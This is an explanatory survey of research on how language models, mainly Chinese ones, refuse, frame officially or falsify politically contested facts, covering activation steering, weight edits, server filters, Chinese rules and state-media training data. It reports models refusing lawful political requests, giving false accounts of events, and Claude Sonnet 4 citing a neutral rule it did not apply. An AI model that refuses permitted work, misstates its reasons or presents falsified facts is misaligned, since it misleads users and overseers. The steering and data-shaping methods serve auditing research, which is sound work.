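# Official narratives in language models: how facts are falsified and how auditors can detect it

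## How a model can be made to give an official account

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model set up to answer questions. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to take to a newspaper, a library or a search engine. Governments that censor those sources have the same reasons to control chatbots, and several ways to do it. The problem is most serious for contested facts, which are checkable claims that a government disputes or suppresses. Most of the research concerns China, whose government regulates what chatbots may output and whose companies publish strong models that anyone can download and examine.

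### Four answers to one question

On 4 June 1989 the Chinese army cleared protesters from Tiananmen Square in Beijing, after shooting civilians on its way there. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to explain the significance of that date. The model replied that it could not provide information on the topic and offered to help with history, culture or technology instead. A reader learns nothing about the event from this refusal, but can at least see that something is missing.

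The two researchers then changed some of the numbers inside the model while it ran. Shifting them in one direction produced an answer that described the government's actions as "aimed at maintaining social stability and national unity". This is official framing, in which the model answers but presents the government's account and leaves out or dismisses the rest. Shifting them in the opposite direction, with the same model and question, produced an account of largely peaceful protests, the use of the military against them and reports of civilian casualties.

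A model can also leave facts out, which is harder to notice. An answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests might cover the economic reforms of the 1980s and the protesters' complaints about corruption, but end before the troops arrive. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, call this avoidance. In their example, a model answered a question about internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

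Falsification means stating something false as if it were true. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested models that accept images, and one answer described the column of tanks near Tiananmen as a "military parade". Pan and Xu report that a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. No government holds that view of Liu, so a false answer can hide a fact without promoting an official story. A single false answer may also be an ordinary mistake.

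Real answers mix these kinds, and researchers draw the lines between them in different places. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), for instance, counts a fluent state-aligned answer as a refusal, so its refusal rates can't be compared with counts of open refusals. Three experts who labelled 200 answers for Yang and colleagues agreed almost perfectly on refusal (0.97, where 1 is complete agreement) but much less on official framing (0.39). In the same study, an automated search for stock phrases of apology caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the official framing.

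Omission is the weakest of the four signs, because short descriptions of photographs leave things out. In the same study, about 85% of all answers omitted or misstated some fact that the researchers expected. Most of these failures were omissions, and the non-Chinese models failed slightly more often than the Chinese ones.

### From text to answer

Training begins with a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. If most of the text about an event repeats one account, the model becomes likely to give that account when it continues text about the event.

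Next, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also train it on preferences. People or other models choose the better of two answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the chosen one more likely. The same procedure teaches a model to be polite, to refuse to help build a bomb, or to refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

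The model converts a question's tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers using weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they differ for every text. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

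Because the program draws tokens at random, the same question can get different answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. When asked about the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, the models usually gave false answers but occasionally gave a correct one. The correct information must still be in the weights, and post-training had made it unlikely to appear in an answer without erasing it.

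### Where an outside party can change the answer

*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) lists the usual methods of restricting a model's output. During training, a developer can filter the text, fine-tune the model or train it on preferences. While the model runs, an operator can add instructions that the user does not see, or have a second model screen the questions and answers. Two other methods are editing the model's weights directly and activation steering, which alters its activations during a conversation.

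| Point of intervention | Who must cooperate | Trace it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Publishers and websites, but nobody at the developer | Official phrases in the training text and in the answers |
| Post-training | The developer | Changed weights, stock answers, training examples in company files |
| Edit to the weights | Anyone with a copy, plus users who adopt the altered one | A difference from the original file |
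| Activation steering | Whoever runs the model | Extra code on the server, nothing in the published weights |
| Hidden instructions | Whoever runs the chatbot | A stored text, and different answers when the model runs without it |
| Outside filter | Whoever runs the chatbot | Errors or cut-off replies that the downloaded model does not give |

A government can fill the web with its own account, or delete the others, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and a foreign developer will unknowingly collect the resulting text. A weight edit also bypasses the developer. Someone downloads a model, changes it slightly to swap one fact for another, and publishes the altered copy, though this achieves little unless people use that copy. Methods that act while the model runs are flexible, because an operator can switch them on for one country or one week. Cyberey and Evans point out that screening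 with a second model costs money and slows the reply.

The case of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows how a trace can help to identify the source of an official account. Users of the web chatbot had met refusals on Chinese politics. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found the same behaviour in the published weights, which people can run on their own machines, so a filter on the website cannot explain it. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these topics it left the reasoning empty and gave a ready-made reply. The team collected about 10,030 English questions with this effect, of which 97.3% drew a stock positive statement about China and 2.7% drew an open refusal. Post-training is the most likely source, since it is hard to see how ordinary web pages would teach a model to skip its reasoning on just these subjects.

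Evidence for filters outside the model tends to be weaker. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) sent political questions to several Qwen models over the internet, and so many requests returned errors that he could not score them. The errors are consistent with an extra filter, as he says, but they could also have many other causes.

### The arithmetic of steering

Write h for the activations at one layer, as a list of numbers, and v for a direction, a list of the same length along which some behaviour varies. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

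h' = h + a v

The number a sets the strength of the shift. To find a direction for refusal, García-Ferrero and colleagues ran a model on 579 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and 562 general questions about China. The simplest version of the method averages the activations for the prompts that draw refusals, subtracts the average for those that draw ordinary answers, and scales the result to length one. A positive value of a then pushes the model towards refusal, and a negative value pushes it away. They applied the shift at every step of the answer, without changing the model's weights, and found that controlling the behaviour well took small shifts at several layers.

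To remove a direction, one first measures how much of it is present:

h' = h - a (h·v) v, with v of length one

Here h·v is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and a = 1. Then h·v = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and h' = (3, 4) - 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). This removes the component along v and leaves the other unchanged. Plain steering with a = -3 would give the same result here, but it subtracts 3 from the component along v whatever its value. Activations of (-1, 4) would become (-4, 4) under steering and (0, 4) under removal.

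The word "removal" fits only when a = 1. With a = 2, the example gives (-3, 4), so the first number is as far from zero as before, but negative. Frank tried values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. Most refusals remained at 2, none remained at 8, and the text began to lose coherence at 20. At a = 8, the first number in the example would go from 3 to -21. The refusals therefore ended when the direction was strongly reversed, which doesn't show what the model does when the direction is merely absent.

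Zero may not be the neutral value, either. Cyberey and Evans, and García-Ferrero and colleagues after them, take the average activations o for prompts that draw neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, and remove only the excess over that point:

h' = h - ((h - o)·v) v

With o = (1, 0), the example now ends at (1, 4). One can then add a v as before, so that every input starts from the same place along the direction.

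An operator can do all this on a server without changing the published file. But removal with a fixed v is a linear operation, so someone can also multiply it into the weights once and distribute the altered file. Casademunt and colleagues tested publicly available copies of Qwen models that had a refusal direction removed from their weights this way. A constant shift can likewise be stored in the file as an extra set of numbers.

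### When the shaping is state-directed

The word "official" describes an answer's content, not its cause. A claim that a state directed the shaping of the answer needs one of three kinds of evidence: a rule that obliges developers to shape such answers, an order to a particular company, or a pattern in the answers that fits no other explanation.

Pan and Xu use a similar definition of censorship, "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion", and point to a rule, China's 2023 measures on generative AI. They caution that their comparison of Chinese and foreign models is observational and does not establish that the rule caused the answers. The rule shows that companies have a duty to restrict content, but proving that a given answer came from that duty would require the order or the training files, and outsiders rarely have either.

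Patterns in a model's answers can have other explanations, which researchers have to rule out. One is ordinary caution about harmful requests. Naseh and colleagues found that an American model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, also declined about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive in China, because many were unsafe requests with a Chinese theme. They therefore kept only questions that three other models did not flag. Another explanation is that Chinese models learn from different text or are less capable. Pan and Xu address this with 30 less sensitive topics, where a general weakness would also show up, and find that the gap between Chinese and foreign models is much smaller on them.

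*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refuse requests for help with mobilising people far more often than requests to express a political position, even when the activity is lawful, nonviolent and supportive of the government. A state's wariness of any independent organisation would explain a refusal to help with a pro-government rally, but fear of causing offence would not. The models also don't seem to be confusing the two kinds of request. When asked to classify requests, three of them correctly marked as non-mobilising 95.2% of the political criticism that called for no collective action. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have stripped Chinese text of material about collective action, so the state's priorities could also reach models through the training data, though missing text would more likely produce ignorance than refusal.

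Patterns from small samples are unreliable. Frank compared questions about China with matched questions about Western events, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. With eight questions of each sort, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 appeared to censor the Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often, but with 32 of each, the difference was 9 points. Amazon's Nova, an American model, showed a gap of 38 points in the larger test. Frank suggests its training data as a possible reason. If he is right, a model can show a strong pattern even if its developer was under no order from China.

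### Facts and values

Whether soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989 is a question of fact, even if a government denies it. Whether public order justified the crackdown is a question of values, so a model that sides with the government on that point is stating an opinion. Many questions mix the two. A question about "the status of Taiwan", for example, could be about who governs it today, which can be checked, or who ought to govern it, which cannot. Cyberey and Evans observe that people's opinions even affect what they call a restriction, which is "safety" when they approve of it and "censorship" when they do not.

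Researchers can preserve the distinction by fixing the facts before the test. Yang and colleagues listed the facts that a faithful description of each picture should convey, and did not count an answer as state-aligned merely because it matched an official position. Casademunt and colleagues worked in finer detail, with more than 1,500 facts across 90 questions, and recorded whether an answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. They took the facts from the answers of another model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked them with a different model, so any error or slant the two shared would count as truth.

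Human readers still disagree when they judge only facts. Two people who coded 128 Chinese-language answers for Frank agreed less about which ones contained wrong facts (0.54, where 1 is complete agreement) than about which were propaganda (0.79).

### What an auditor can reach

An auditor who can only ask a model questions can sort its answers into the four kinds, repeat a question many times, and compare answers across languages or topics. The auditor can't tell from these answers whether a false one came from the weights, a hidden instruction or a filter, because all three can produce the same text.

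An auditor who has the weights can run the model without the operator's instructions and filters, and can read and steer its activations. If the public chatbot uses the same weights, any difference between the two points to something added on the server. Large models can be impractical to study this way even when their weights are available. Casademunt and colleagues examined the internals only of models small enough for a single graphics processor. For three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, they left out every technique that required handling the weights, although all three are free to download.

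At the fullest level of access, an auditor also has a reference model to compare with the suspect one. This can be a different model or an earlier version of the same one. An earlier version is better for finding an edit, because subtracting one set of weights from the other shows every weight that changed, but developers do not always publish one. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to compare Qwen3-8B with a model of a different design, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the American company Meta. The comparison revealed the direction in Qwen that moved the answer about 4 June, as well as a direction in Llama for American exceptionalism. A difference between two models does not show which of them someone has shaped, or who did it. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the direction in Qwen came from deliberate training or from the text the model learned from.

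## What governments require and what tests of deployed chatbots have found

### China's rules for public chatbots

China regulates chatbots through a short legal text and a longer technical standard. The legal text is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. It covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

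Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids output that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image. An accurate account of soldiers shooting civilians could fall under the ban on harming the nation's image, because the wording makes no exception for true statements. But the same clause also forbids "false and harmful information". It names no historical event and prescribes no answer, so companies have to work out for themselves which answers would get them into trouble.

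Article 17 also requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they open to the public. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's count of 238 services that completed this process in 2024. The measures are narrower than Pan and Xu's description, which says that every Chinese model needs approval before its release. Article 2 exempts companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer that only published model weights could at least argue that the duty does not apply to it, though the best-known Chinese developers also run public chatbots.

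The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, is more exact. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction ties it to the registration process. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to meet the standard, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

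Its first requirements concern the training text. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must not collect anything from that source. If six pages in a sample of 100 from a foreign news site contained such information, the developer could not collect the site's unobjectionable pages either. The developer repeats the check after collection, then filters what remains using keywords, classifiers or human spot checks.

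For later training, the standard suggests a bank of test questions that can draw risky answers from the model. The developer uses the bank to improve the model and retests the model after each update. It can also fine-tune the model on specially labelled examples. At least one reviewer must approve each example, the labelling rules should cover all 31 kinds of risk in the standard's appendix, and the company should store these examples apart from its other data. Outsiders would learn from this file which answers the company had trained its model to give and to avoid.

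To pass, at least 90% of a sample of the finished model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any further processing, so a developer can't pass just by putting a filter on its website. The restriction has to come from the model or from the instructions it runs with, and anything trained into the weights stays in every copy of the model. A model that passes may still fail on up to one answer in ten, so a filter can still be useful.

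The standard also limits refusals. A chatbot must decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. A predecessor from February 2024, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already included a separate bank of questions for testing refusals. A company whose chatbot may not refuse freely or harm the nation's image has a reason to train the model to give an official account or leave facts out, though the standard doesn't order this. Under its accuracy clause, developers are to reduce errors and bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". "Mainstream perception" could include an official version of events.

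It is less clear how strictly the authorities apply these rules. In a note on the English translation, CSET doubts that the more demanding parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly. Pan and Xu give some evidence of enforcement. They quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, on audits in which CAC teams checked how often models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions. They also quote the regulator's public report on a campaign from April to July 2025 against the misuse of AI. According to the report, the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, now blocked politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. Of the documents that Pan and Xu cite, the report comes closest to an order to a particular company, but it concerns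 data sources and filters and doesn't mention any particular answer.

### Written demands elsewhere

Many governments restrict political speech but have no rules about chatbots. Thailand, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Cambodia all enforce laws against criticising or insulting the authorities, such as the Thai law that protects the king. These laws apply to speakers and publishers, and do not require a model to pass a test before release. They could still affect a model's answers if a developer fears prosecution, or if the model has learned from its training text that certain criticism is illegal. India's 2023 data protection bill, which Pan and Xu mention as a contrast with China, concerns the handling of personal information.

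The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took comments until 31 July 2026 on a draft policy statement aimed, at least on paper, at hidden shaping of answers. In its notice, the FTC (2026) warned that companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving consumers, which is illegal. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the agency's example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question in order to correct "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by disclosing such aims prominently enough to its customers.

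The American agency would act after a service is in use, based on what the company had led its customers to believe, whereas a Chinese service has to register before it opens. The proposal is also part of a dispute between the federal government and the states. President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", and in its notice the agency accuses Colorado of coercing companies through such a law.

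Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth. Their objection is strongest for contested facts. Officials must decide what the correct answer is before they can find that a company distorted it, and they have an interest in the outcome when their own government disputes the fact. The disclosure option reduces this problem, because a company could keep its answers and describe its aims. It would not help a company that has no ideological aim and only disagrees with the officials about the facts.

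### What Chinese models refuse

To test how chatbots answer in practice, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and individual Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. In most cases, they asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

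In Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Some refusals had little to do with politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

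The evidence on false answers is weaker. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were around 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. The category is also wider than falsification, since it includes answers that leave out the main facts or dispute the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so a difference of two or three percentage points means little.

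Pan and Xu also compared answers in Chinese and English to test whether censored Chinese training text was the only cause of the restrictions. If it were, a model should be much more restrictive in Chinese than in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Training text could still explain part of that larger gap. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates describe systems that few people still use.

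*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) covers newer models and avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies' models. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful and nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the share of English requests that the models openly refused.

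| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For the same petition in a Chinese city, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics can't explain the difference, because only the location changed.

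A simpler comparison in the same study shows why this design is useful. The researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. Reluctance rose on the political requests by 18 percentage points more in the Chinese models than in the American ones. But when the researchers tried every way of relabelling four of the eight models as Chinese, about 24% of the arrangements produced a difference at least that large. Leaving out two of the American models removed the difference.

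Language made a larger difference here than in Pan and Xu's test. The gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English, though it didn't disappear. This is partly because the models often deflected instead of refusing, by sending the user to official channels or qualifying their help so heavily that it was of little use. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. When the researchers counted them as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grew but remained smaller than in English. An auditor who searched only for refusals would have judged the models far more open in Chinese than they were. Successive Qwen models show a related shift from refusal to official framing.

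These rates measure how often models refused to help with an activity, not how often they suppressed facts. A model might refuse to plan a petition in Beijing yet accurately describe a past protest there. The researchers also counted blocks by an outside filter as refusals, including error codes from Qwen's content inspection, so the rates combine refusals by the models with blocks by the companies' servers.

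### Filters between the model and the reader

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues separated the effects of the filters from those of the models. For a week in March 2025, they entered 80 sensitive questions into the websites of five chatbots: Baidu's, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked the questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, which revealed text that the servers had sent but the websites did not leave on the screen.

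When testers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the server sent a correct answer that named Xi Jinping and his position in the Communist Party. A filter then removed the answer, and the website showed a warning about inappropriate content instead. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that arrived before such a block was on average almost as long as a normal answer.

Some filters stopped the question before any answer began, some acted after the chatbot had searched the web, and others cut off the answer as it appeared. In four of the five services, the filters on questions blocked the same ones in every run. In Chinese, all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", a code for 4 June. The filters on answers were much less consistent. Of 349 questions that triggered them at least once, only 29 did so in all five runs. Filters that look for certain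 words would produce this pattern if applied to answers, because the model words its answer differently each time.

The five companies operate under the same law, but their chatbots blocked questions at very different rates. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The law evidently leaves companies a lot of discretion. Doubao may not be the most open of the five, since it could restrict more through training, which the team did not measure. In a smaller test, the team found the same kinds of blocking in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so the filters also affect users outside China.

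Users often can't tell that a filter has acted. When DeepSeek blocked a question, the page looked much as it did when the model refused, and the team had to inspect the network traffic to tell the two apart. Doubao's filter ended an answer with an apology that looked like part of it. Baidu's page sometimes showed only the beginning of an answer, in some cases just a word or two, although the server had sent all of it. Refusal counts taken from a website therefore combine the effects of the model and the filter.

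Every block in the study either removed text or replaced it with an error message, an apology or a suggestion to change the subject. A filter could in principle insert a false account of an event, but none of these did, so the official framing and false statements that other researchers have found must have come from somewhere else. One possible source is web search, because a chatbot that searches before it answers relies on what the search returns. Baidu's chatbot took 45% of its links from Baidu's own site, and Doubao took 22% from the news platform of its parent company, ByteDance. But the selection was not purely official, since the results across the five services also included Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which China blocks.

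Training is the other main possibility, and DeepSeek seems to have used both training and filters. Naseh and colleagues traced its stock answers to the published weights, and Ablove and colleagues found a separate filter on the site. Removing one would leave the other in place. The two studies examined different models, R1 and V3, so they don't show how much each method contributes in either one.

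### American models and restrictive rulers

Some non-Chinese models also treat certain governments more gently than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested eight American models, including one of Meta's, and two Chinese models in March 2026. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. The study covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers asked their questions in English, from an Australian internet address, through cloud services whose additional content filters they had turned off.

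They asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as the table shows for eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
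| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, has the largest gap in the table, ahead of both Chinese models. One Google model has a large gap and another has none. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that a developer's home country determines the size of its models' gap, at least for requests of this kind. The Board's researchers counted limericks that contained no criticism as refusals, so these figures include some evasions.

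Some refusals contained false statements about the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, saying it couldn't target world leaders, "regardless of country". But it made the flyer every time the target was Donald Trump or King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would think a neutral rule had applied.

Laws against insulting the monarch appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning for almost all the requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, although those laws do not apply to someone in Australia. This suggests the model had learned about the laws and connected them with the request. But as the Board points out, a model's stated reasoning is not a reliable account of what produced its answer.

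The models did not adopt the official accounts of the governments they avoided criticising. The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models refused equally often for both groups of places, at 41%. When they did answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments. Llama 4 Maverick advised against supporting them in every answer it gave, nearly always on human rights grounds. The models were also less likely to recommend joining a protest against these governments, but they often cited the danger and legal risk to the protester. Their refusals to make flyers against governments they condemn seem to reflect caution more than loyalty.

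The Board interprets the results as a sign that restrictive speech laws may be spreading through models to people in free countries. The average supports this interpretation, but several individual results don't fit it. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia and against Xi Jinping, but it and Gemini 3 Pro made every flyer against Erdogan, even though Turkey enforces laws against insulting the president. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about the authorities in Taiwan, which protects free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject appears in their training text, which overlaps only partly with what the law forbids. With five places in each group, the study can't separate the two explanations.

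### From a pattern to a cause

Pan and Xu note that their version of ChatGLM came out before the measures took effect and refused 10% of the time, compared with 32% to 60% for the later Chinese models. The refusal rates of American models hardly changed over the same period. This is what one would expect if the measures had raised refusal rates, but the evidence comes from a single early model, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it was less restricted.

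In the experiment that changed only the place names, the American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, by 23 points, although China's rules do not govern services offered outside China. Caution about users' safety and the influence of training text can apparently produce a gap without any order from the state. The gap for the Chinese models was 62 points. The 39-point difference could be attributed to Chinese regulation only if Chinese and American companies used similar text and similar safety training, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

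*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* leaves three explanations open. Developers may restrict more than the law requires because giving a forbidden answer would harm them more than refusing unnecessarily. Safety training on other subjects may have made models cautious about politics too, although that should make a model reluctant in general, not especially about China. Or models may have learned the restriction from their training text. The researchers observed only answers, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

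Documents, rather than better questions, could solve this problem. Google, Meta and X already publish figures on government requests to remove content from their platforms. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to do the same for requests that affect a model's answers, at every stage from training to daily operation, and to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced an answer. Such disclosures would help most with direct orders. They would not reveal the influence of a government that had never contacted the developer and had affected the model only through its training text. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) mentions a study in *Nature* that found such an influence in American models, without evidence that any government had intended it.

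## How state-controlled media reach models through training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, traces official text from Chinese propaganda offices to the answers of American chatbots. AI companies collect much of their training text from the open web. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out that state media are often free to read there, while independent newspapers increasingly charge for access or go to court to keep their articles out of training data. Chinese authorities also send newspapers scripted articles with orders to print them, and other websites copy the wording. A model trained on this text could repeat the party's account even though nobody at the company that built it wanted this.

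The team assembled two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had used statistical prediction to link to government scripts, so a few may be the newspapers' own work. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping.

### Finding official text in the training data

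The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages that developers can use to train models. It contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. For each pair of documents, a program compared the runs of five consecutive words and scored their similarity from 0, if the documents shared no such run, to 1, if they used the same runs in the same proportions. The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that the documents had copied from each other or from a common source in 86% of the pairs, and the other judged that they had in 95%.

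About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the official wording.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because a page counts as a match if it shares a few passages, but counts as Wikipedia only if it comes from Wikipedia's own address. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

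OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised any of the official phrases. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted near matches, so that a missing comma would not rule out a phrase. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as they completed from common phrases found elsewhere on the Chinese web.

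The models' training data probably included this material. Official language is repetitive, so a model might correctly complete a slogan it had never seen, but this explanation is unlikely because the official phrases were on average less predictable than the ordinary ones. Neither the search nor the memorisation test can show that the material changed the models' answers.

### What the text does to a model

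To find out, the team had to change a model's training text and watch what happened. This is the only one of the six studies that can show that state media cause a change in answers. It used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining, the first stage of training, with up to 64,000 examples of one of three kinds:

- scripted news articles
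- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text

They then fine-tuned every version on the same English examples so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the new answer or the original model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would rate the new answer more favourable about half the time.

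After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but less so. The comparison with matched newspaper articles is the most informative, because it suggests that government scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. However, the articles were matched loosely, on topics as broad as "local politics", so the two sets could differ in more than who wrote them.

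When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China's system as "people's democracy". Classifying a government is partly a matter of judgement, but some answers contained claims that are easier to check. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on general web pages answered that China has a multi-party electoral system, which is misleading at best because no party may compete with the Communist Party for power. The version trained on ordinary state-controlled news gave a more candid answer, mentioning that candidates need government approval. An auditor could not have worked out from these two answers which model had been trained on more propaganda.

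The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. It was weaker in English. The experiment gave similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The official slant shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, so even post-training with no political purpose can affect how much of the slant remains.

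The 80% figure is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot. Llama was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to retain late material better than early material. A company would mix such articles into a far larger body of text. The experiment is closer to synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on documents written to implant a chosen claim.

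### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learn from state media in the same way, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, compared with 52.8%, which is close to chance, on 191 questions about other subjects.

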